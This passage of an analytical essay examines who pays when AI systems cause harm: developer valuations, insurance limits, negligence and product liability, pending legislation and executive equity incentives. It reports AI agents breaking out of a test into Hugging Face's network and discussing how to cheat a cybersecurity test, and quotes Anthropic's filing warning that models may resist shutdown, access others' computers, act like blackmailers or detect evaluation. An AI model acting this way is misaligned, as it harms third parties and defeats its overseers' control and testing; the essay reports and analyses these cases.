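The table also gives every company the same prize, but large developers may have more to gain because they can usually sell a better system to more customers. If success always raised a company's value by a fifth, shareholders would accept any risk below one in six, whether the company was worth $5 billion or $5 trillion. A higher valuation makes a company more careful only if the valuation grows faster than the reward for taking risks.

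Competition weakens the argument further, because a developer whose high valuation depends on winning a race has a reason to keep racing. Suppose that if the $500 billion developer rejects the project, a rival goes ahead and the developer's value falls to $300 billion. Its shareholders would then choose between $300 billion for certain and a chance of $600 billion, so they would accept any risk below 50%.

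In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He takes that to be about the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many of the startups probably could not, because their main assets were software, brands and skilled employees. Those employees can leave, and California law doesn't let companies stop them from joining a competitor.

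Trout was less sure about the best-funded startups. He used figures that valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and thought it might raise the money from investors if the bill didn't frighten them. He thought OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, was in a similar position but could soon go bankrupt if its investors rushed to sell. He considered xAI safer, mainly because Elon Musk was behind it.

Those early 2025 valuations are far out of date. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A $20 billion bill would be less than 1.5% of that, so OpenAI now looks much more able to pay than it did to Trout. But a valuation is based on what investors will pay for some of the shares in good times, not on cash the company holds, and OpenAI would need investors' money just after a disaster.

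Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay is not the main problem with their incentives. He thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. He also considers the standard model too simple, because it leaves out future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy and everything people want besides money. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

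That conclusion does not extend to the largest harms. Trout chose $20 billion because he was studying what insurance could do, and the figure is sensible for that purpose, but it is a thousandth of the damage in the invented case. Even Alphabet or Microsoft, with market values in the low trillions when he wrote, would be judgment-proof against a loss of $20 trillion.

### Small developers and published models

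A smaller developer can run out of money after harms that fall well short of a catastrophe. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, was worth $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises a company's reorganization or sale. Parents in several states had sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and led some to take their own lives.

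Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported that the company listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million in court papers. These broad estimates do not show how much it owed to lenders, suppliers or people with legal claims. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property, which would cover between a fifth and two fifths of the listed liabilities. Other bidders may offer more, and because the license is nonexclusive, the company can still sell the rest of the business.

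dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settlements with families earlier in the year. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* adds that Google, which had licensed the company's technology, was a party to the agreements. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued. Character.AI hopes to resolve all the remaining claims together in the bankruptcy, but declined to comment on how the process might affect them, so it is unknown what those plaintiffs will recover. Plaintiffs who also have a claim against Google may recover the most, because Google can pay.

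Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff. Its bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that damages ruined it or that limited liability had made it careless. It does show that a company valued at a billion dollars can have little left to pay claimants three years later.

Open-weight models make damages even harder to collect. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies. The copies will still exist if the developer goes bankrupt, and people harmed after that may have no company to sue. The person who misused the model may also be unable to pay.

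A small developer can therefore release a model capable of great harm while risking only its modest assets. Some open-weight developers are larger, and Meta could pay very large damages. But victims would first have to prove that Meta was legally responsible for what someone else did with an altered copy of its model.

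## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. OpenAI admits that its agents did it and could easily pay for the damage, so Hugging Face doesn't have to identify the culprit or worry that OpenAI would go bankrupt. Even so, Hugging Face has not sued. The first lawsuit over the breach came from a group that, as far as it knows, no agent has attacked, and the group is seeking an injunction, not compensation.

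### A victim that did not sue

Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI was testing two models with reduced safety restrictions when an agent obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. An independent review found that several hundred agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

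Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. The $100 million is less than 0.01% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September. The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that he told CNN he was not suing because he thought cooperation mattered more than conflict, and because a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the biggest AI developers.

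His decision may have been sensible for Hugging Face, but liability gives a developer a reason to take care only if the developer expects victims to claim. Suppose a developer's agents cost 40 companies $500,000 each, and only four of them sue and win. The developer pays $2 million for $20 million of harm, so it would save $3 million by skipping a $5 million precaution that would have prevented all the harm. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Many of those third parties may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

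Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that once Hugging Face had indicated it would not take legal action and Nvidia had agreed to buy the company, he thought it important that "somebody do it". LASST says the incident forced it to divert staff and money, which it argues gives it the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also calls OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice. This is a legal version of the economists' complaint about AI developers. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

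LASST's other main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission. The federal equivalent requires intent and lets victims sue once they have lost $5,000. Hugging Face could probably show that much loss, but Dickinson Wright points out that knowledge or intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew or were willfully blind.

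OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, because section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred that defense since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. Foreseeability may be the most important of these defenses for AI, because a developer can argue that nobody expected the particular behavior without blaming the AI.

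### Proving that the developer was careless

If Hugging Face changed its mind, it could also sue for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. California's general negligence rule has no exception for software. An analysis by the California Legislature summarizes the rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

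The law professor Ryan Calo expects negligence to be the main legal basis for holding AI makers liable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

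American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss. Suppose that closer monitoring of agents costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million. If the victim's expert puts the probability at 5%, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer was careless. If the developer's expert puts it at 0.5%, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer was right to save its money. For ordinary accidents, past records help a court choose between the experts. For a first accident of its kind, there are hardly any.

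The facts of the Hugging Face breach may make this question somewhat easier for a court. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity and then supervised the agents poorly. OpenAI could defend disabling the classifiers, because a test with them on would not measure everything the model can do. Poor supervision would be harder to defend, because supervision matters more when safeguards are weaker.

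Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, while Delangue has called the breach the first cyberattack by autonomous agents. The researchers' explanation is less alarming but would probably be worse for OpenAI in court, because companies have known for decades that they should isolate dangerous software properly. A judge might accept that nobody could have foreseen a new kind of machine behavior. That defense will weaken, though, because after July 2026 a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that agents break out of tests.

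Victims don't always need to know what happened inside a model. In an example from the law professor Anat Lior, a self-driving car runs a red light, and a court could reasonably infer fault without studying the car's data. The same seems true of an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server. The inference would be much weaker if a terrorist used a chatbot's answers together with textbooks and help from friends, because the victims would have to show that the chatbot made a difference.

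Negligence law also leaves out some losses. California courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial harm to people who had no prior relationship with the defendant. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face might face the same objection if it sued for the cost of its investigation. If an AI system shut down a region's power grid, most of the loss might fall on businesses that couldn't open, and they might not be able to recover it.

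### When software is a product

Product liability would make a victim's case easier to prove, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, but it did not rule that the company had to pay.

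In lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). More than a year and a half after the shooting, the parties were still arguing about whether the law allows such claims.

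A pending New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. By late October the bill had passed one committee but neither house. Its injury clause protects users, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in.

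Europe has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect extremely hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can't use a contract to escape liability to the victim. But the directive generally exempts a manufacturer from liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is a promising defense for developers who don't fully understand their own systems.

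The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, since it compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. More fundamentally, product liability applies to things companies sell or supply, and OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. A developer's most powerful system may be dangerous for months before it becomes a product, and people harmed in that period would generally have to sue for negligence.

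### Dividing the bill

OpenAI built the models, ran the test and chose the task, so LASST argues that it "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Few cases will be this simple. A shop might build an agent on another company's model, run it in a third company's data center and have an employee give it instructions. If the agent damages a supplier's computers, the supplier has four possible defendants.

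According to Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. By this reasoning, responsibility would fall first on the company that deployed the system. Lior, by contrast, thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though hosts and deployers may share it if their choices contributed to the harm. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it remains unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or share that responsibility with users.

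The rule for collecting the money can matter as much as the division of blame. Suppose that a court puts the supplier's loss at $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the shop and 10% to the cloud company, but the shop has only $1 million:

| | Each pays only its own share | Anyone can have to pay the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 million | $8 million |
| Shop | $1 million | $1 million |
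| Cloud company | $1 million | $1 million |
| Supplier recovers | $7 million | $10 million |

In the second column, the supplier collects the missing $3 million from the developer, though it could also have pursued the cloud company. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. It gives a rich developer a reason to care about which customers it supplies and what they do with its model, because it may have to pay the share of any who can't.

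A victim can also bear part of the blame. Some of OpenAI's agents got past access controls by using login credentials that other organizations had left exposed. California's ban on the autonomy defense doesn't stop a developer from arguing that an organization with poor security should pay for some of its own loss.

### What contracts move

A developer can pass much of its exposure to its customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Commercial software contracts also commonly limit what a supplier owes a customer to roughly a year's fees. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty agent might recover only 4% of its loss.

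The supplier in the earlier example never signed such a contract, so it can still sue the developer. But if the contract requires the shop to reimburse the developer, the shop bears the loss, up to the $1 million it has. Such terms therefore reduce the developer's exposure most when its customers are large. One justification for them is that the customer decides what access the agent gets and how closely it is watched. They make much less sense for model flaws that no customer could find.

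In their commercial terms, OpenAI and Anthropic do promise to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as claims that the service infringes someone's copyright. Customers can evidently get developers to accept a risk that might otherwise deter sales. But a promise about copyright doesn't help a business whose AI agent has broken into another company's server.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which she released in March 2026, would weaken these contracts. It would bar enforcement of clauses that unreasonably limit liability, and would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Developers would face both negligence and strict liability claims.

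### Fines and government lawsuits

Governments can penalize a developer even if no victim sues. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

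For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. A California fine of $1 million would be 0.002% of its revenue, which it earns in about ten minutes. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the same fine would be 0.2%. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding of wrongdoing could do more damage than the fine, but the state penalties alone give a large company little reason to delay a release.

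The state fines also punish developers for failing to publish safety plans, follow them or report incidents, rather than for the harm itself. *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes a similar law, Senate Bill 315, which Illinois passed in 2026. The law requires developers to explain how they assess the risk of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The published plans may also help victims in court, because a company that ignores its own safety plan will have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

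State attorneys general can seek injunctions as well as fines. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, before the breach, alleging that the company knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes this as the first such suit by a state. News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction in September. Among other things, the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

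An order like that could cost OpenAI far more than damages for a small breach, and it would take effect before a worse accident. A local judge would also have to decide what safeguards a whole technology needs. OpenAI says it wants to work with states on policies that apply to the entire industry.

### A shield for the largest harms

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have limited AI developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not have been liable if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

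The shield would have protected developers that were careless but not reckless, and only from liability for the worst outcomes. A careless developer could owe compensation for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion. In the earlier example of a hypothetical $500 billion company with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, the shield could raise the shareholders' expected gain from $94 billion to as much as $99 billion, because they would no longer lose the company in court, although they might still lose it in other ways.

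Fear of ruinous lawsuits could keep useful AI systems off the market, which is a reason to protect developers that follow good safety practices. But that reason better supports a shield that depends on how well the developer controlled the danger. SB 3444 required developers to publish documents, which is much easier than making a model safe.

### The federal government's bet on liability

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that liability law would be more effective. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences.

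Under this approach, officials don't have to guess which precautions a developer should take, and a company that expects to pay for accidents can look for the cheapest way to avoid them. But legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough, and few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer must be. A developer that can't predict what a court will require may take too few precautions, or may spend money on ones that look good in court but don't make anyone safer.

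Senate negotiators were debating a statutory "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen (2026) reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would address the main weakness of negligence for very large harms, which is that a court examines the precautions only after the accident. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

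Anthropic has circulated its own, narrower draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it convinced a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading AI companies has come close to causing that much harm, so the government would need to prove a danger much larger than any on record.

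Other proposals would make it easier for victims to sue. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft with that aim on October 7. Two bills, the CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy AI Agent Accountability Act, would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because Democrats won control of Congress in November while Trump remained president.

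A federal duty of care could leave victims worse off. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, though the negotiators had not published it by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Negligence and most product liability claims arise under state law. If the final bill also displaced those claims and let only the commerce secretary enforce the new duty, Hugging Face would have fewer ways to recover its losses than it has now. Blackburn's draft avoids this by expressly preserving "a body of common law", the judge-made rules that include negligence.

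## Equity, ownership and pay at AI companies

An executive who owns a lot of shares loses money when the company fails, but this aligns his interests with those of other shareholders, not with those of people outside the company. In the earlier example of a $500 billion developer, shareholders expect to gain $94 billion from a project that costs society $101 billion on average. A chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would expect to gain $94 million. One with 5% would expect to gain $4.7 billion, and so would have a stronger reason to approve the project.

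A large stake gives outsiders some protection in smaller accidents, because an executive who owns 5% of the shares in effect pays 5% of any damages the company can afford.

### Who owns the developers

Details of who owns Anthropic became public when it prepared to sell shares. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), a registration statement that includes the prospectus for investors, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it in November. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, the kind that the public can buy. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the whole company at about $1.1 trillion at that price, before counting options and similar claims,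 so each founder owns a little under 2% of it.

Anthropic's founders together own roughly an eighth of the company but hold most of the votes. Founder LLC, in which each founder has one vote, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders' ordinary shares bring their total to about 61%. If they gave up $10 billion of the company's value to make a model safer, they would lose about $1.25 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. Both caution and mistakes therefore cost the founders less than they would cost a sole owner.

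Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has 9.5 million shares, more than 98% of them in the form of options. In theory, this makes risk more attractive to him than to someone who holds shares. But he joined in April 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value. If most of his options date from then, their purchase price is probably low enough that they behave much like ordinary shares.

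OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would own about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has sold new shares. The foundation has a reason to want a high valuation, because its charitable budget depends on the value of its stake.

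Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring. A rise in OpenAI's value therefore doesn't directly make him richer. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had invested in many other technology companies, some of which did business with OpenAI. Running OpenAI also brings him power and fame, which he would keep only as long as the company did well.

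| Holder | Share of the company | Power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Each Anthropic founder | A little under 2% | One of seven votes in Founder LLC |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% (October 2025) | Appoints OpenAI's directors |
| Sam Altman | None (October 2025) | Runs OpenAI and sits on its board |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% of Meta (2025) | About 61% of Meta's votes (2025) |

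Zuckerberg has far more money in his company than any Anthropic founder has in theirs, but Meta's record shows that a large stake can do little to protect outsiders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting for years when activist shareholders raised the subject at annual meetings. The settlement doesn't prove that Zuckerberg's shares made him less careful, but his huge stake and nearly complete control did not lead him to settle the matter early.

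Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, that would leave each of them with about $4 billion instead of $20 billion. The pledge reduces what they personally stand to gain and lose from taking risks by the same proportion, so a bet that was good for their finances before the pledge is still good afterwards.

The pledge could even make the founders more willing to take risks. Someone who keeps his money has little use for a second $20 billion and would probably refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling his fortune and a 40% chance of losing it. A donor who thinks every billion does as much good as the last would accept, because the gamble raises the expected donation by a fifth. The founders may not think like this, but the pledge alone is weak evidence that they will be careful.

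Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The fund would let the public gain if the company succeeds. But if a catastrophe ruined Anthropic, the shares would be worthless when victims needed the money.

### Selling before the danger shows

An executive can avoid even the losses that shareholders bear by selling in time. Suppose he holds $100 million of shares in a company that could skip some safety work. Skipping it would raise the share price by 10% at once but add a 15% chance that the company becomes worthless within three years. If he has to keep all his shares, their expected value falls to $93.5 million, which gives him a financial reason to object. But selling half at the higher price, before buyers notice the danger, would raise his expected total to $101.75 million and give him a reason to agree.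 He gains on average if he can sell more than about 40% of his shares this way.

A shareholder who sells keeps the cash even if a disaster follows, unless the law or his contract allows someone to recover it. The buyers bear the risk instead. Making him keep his shares for three years would remove this conflict with other investors, but he would still accept any chance of ruin below about 9% in return for a 10% gain, however much the disaster harmed strangers.

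Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range the company had announced on November 10. At the final price of $83, each founder received about $280 million. This was only 1.4% of each holding, far too little to change the decision in the example. But $280 million is enough to keep a family rich for generations, so a founder who then lost the other $20 billion could still live almost as comfortably as before.

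*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Lock-up agreements prevent most existing holders from selling their remaining shares for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders for up to a year. Banks use lock-ups to prevent a rush of selling that would depress the price. Lock-ups do little to keep insiders financially exposed to dangers that emerge slowly, because a serious flaw in an AI system, or in the models built with its help, could take longer than a year to appear.

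Private companies also let employees sell shares. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by each current or former employee who had worked there for at least two years, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports a limit of $2 million per person, so anyone with more than $10 million of shares had to keep over 80%. OpenAI did not set so low a limit in October 2025, when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion.

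Employees sell shares for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house or not wanting all their savings in one company. Those who sold shares to Anthropic in 2025 missed a very large rise in price. Cash can also make employees more willing to speak up, since someone with $2 million in the bank can afford to resign over safety.

Unsold shares can also discourage employees from warning the public about dangers. Employees usually earn shares over several years, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI went further and asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, at the risk of losing even vested equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. Under such terms, employees who warned the public about a danger could lose most of their savings, so holding more equity would have given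 them more reason to stay silent.

### What bank executives kept and lost

After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators argued that pay could not have encouraged reckless lending, because the heads of the failed banks had lost fortunes in their own shares. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), the law and economics scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann checked this claim for Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. They added up how much the top five executives at each bank made from cash bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008.

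The Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion and the Lehman executives about $1 billion, mostly by selling shares. These sums were substantially larger than the value of the shares the executives had owned at the start of 2000, so they came out well ahead over the whole period, even though the shares they still held lost nearly all their value. Long-term shareholders who had not sold lost nearly everything.

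The study covers only two banks and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the executives took bigger risks because of their pay. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann conclude only that the executives' losses at the end don't rule this out. A measure of someone's skin in the game should count everything they have received from the risky business, including money taken out in good years, because an executive can lose heavily in a collapse and still be hundreds of millions of dollars richer than when he started.

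*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, examined whether banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more at stake, as would be expected if a large stake made a chief executive careful. It compared nearly 100 large American banks, using 2006 data on each chief executive's pay, shares and options. It measured the banks' performance by their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits in 2008.

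Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks also did no worse when their chief executives received more options or a larger part of their pay in cash bonuses. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis. They lost at least $30 million on average on their holdings, though the typical loss was much smaller.

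These executives seem to have taken risks they wrongly thought were good for shareholders. That fits Taleb and Sandis's concession about overconfident executives, and it weakens the case of critics who blame bonuses and options. But banks with larger executive stakes may have differed in other ways, and a single crisis is limited evidence. The study also measures only losses to shareholders, not the harm each bank did to borrowers, taxpayers or people who lost their jobs in the recession.

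The findings about Bear Stearns and Lehman are compatible with those about the larger group, because an executive can sell some shares every year to diversify, keep many others and fail to see a crash coming. The bank evidence counts against the simplest remedy for AI developers, giving executives more shares. Even shareholders got no visible protection when executives held large stakes in their banks, and bystanders to AI share fewer interests with executives than shareholders do.

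### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Models might resist shutdown, gain access to other organizations' computers or behave in ways that resemble blackmail, and those that help build their successors might pass on flaws that are hard to detect. The company tries to reduce such dangers but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

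Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also admitted a basic weakness in its tests. Models may detect that they are being evaluated, which makes it harder to judge how they would behave otherwise. Taleb and Sandis describe a similar problem, in which a client can't see the foundations a builder has laid, but an AI developer can't fully inspect its own model either.

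Anthropic said in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm from its models and that its contracts and insurance might not protect it enough. It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers were already reluctant to cover AI risks. In 2025, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

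These warnings present harm to the world mainly as a threat to the company. Anthropic told investors that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also quotes a warning that an accident at any leading developer could provoke a backlash against all of them. The focus on the company is little evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because the risk section is meant to tell investors how they could lose money. The backlash warning does confirm that the company expects to suffer from other developers' accidents, much as the labs do in Gan's model.

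The warnings are also vague about probability. The State of AI reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for systems much more capable than people. Investors might reasonably react differently to "more than 10%" than to "could pose". The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. However, Hubinger's figure is one employee's opinion, and a company can hardly state a precise probability that its own experts dispute.

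The legal purpose of the warnings is to protect investors and, indirectly, the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, if a registration statement contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important, people who buy shares in the offering can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. The warnings would make it hard for a shareholder who lost money after a disaster to argue that Anthropic had concealed this kind of danger.

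Bystanders get no such benefit. They can't sue under this law because they did not buy shares, and the warning does not create a fund to compensate them or require the company to take precautions. It doesn't take away their rights either, because nobody consents to a risk just because a company has described it to investors. A victim might even use the filing in court, since Anthropic would have trouble claiming that it could not foresee a model breaking into a stranger's computers after warning investors about that. A general warning about catastrophe would help much less in proving that a particular accident was foreseeable.

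### Can a mission outweigh the money?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. They must also consider "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express. This duty covers bystanders, and an ordinary company's charter contains nothing like it. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law does not let bystanders enforce the duty. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

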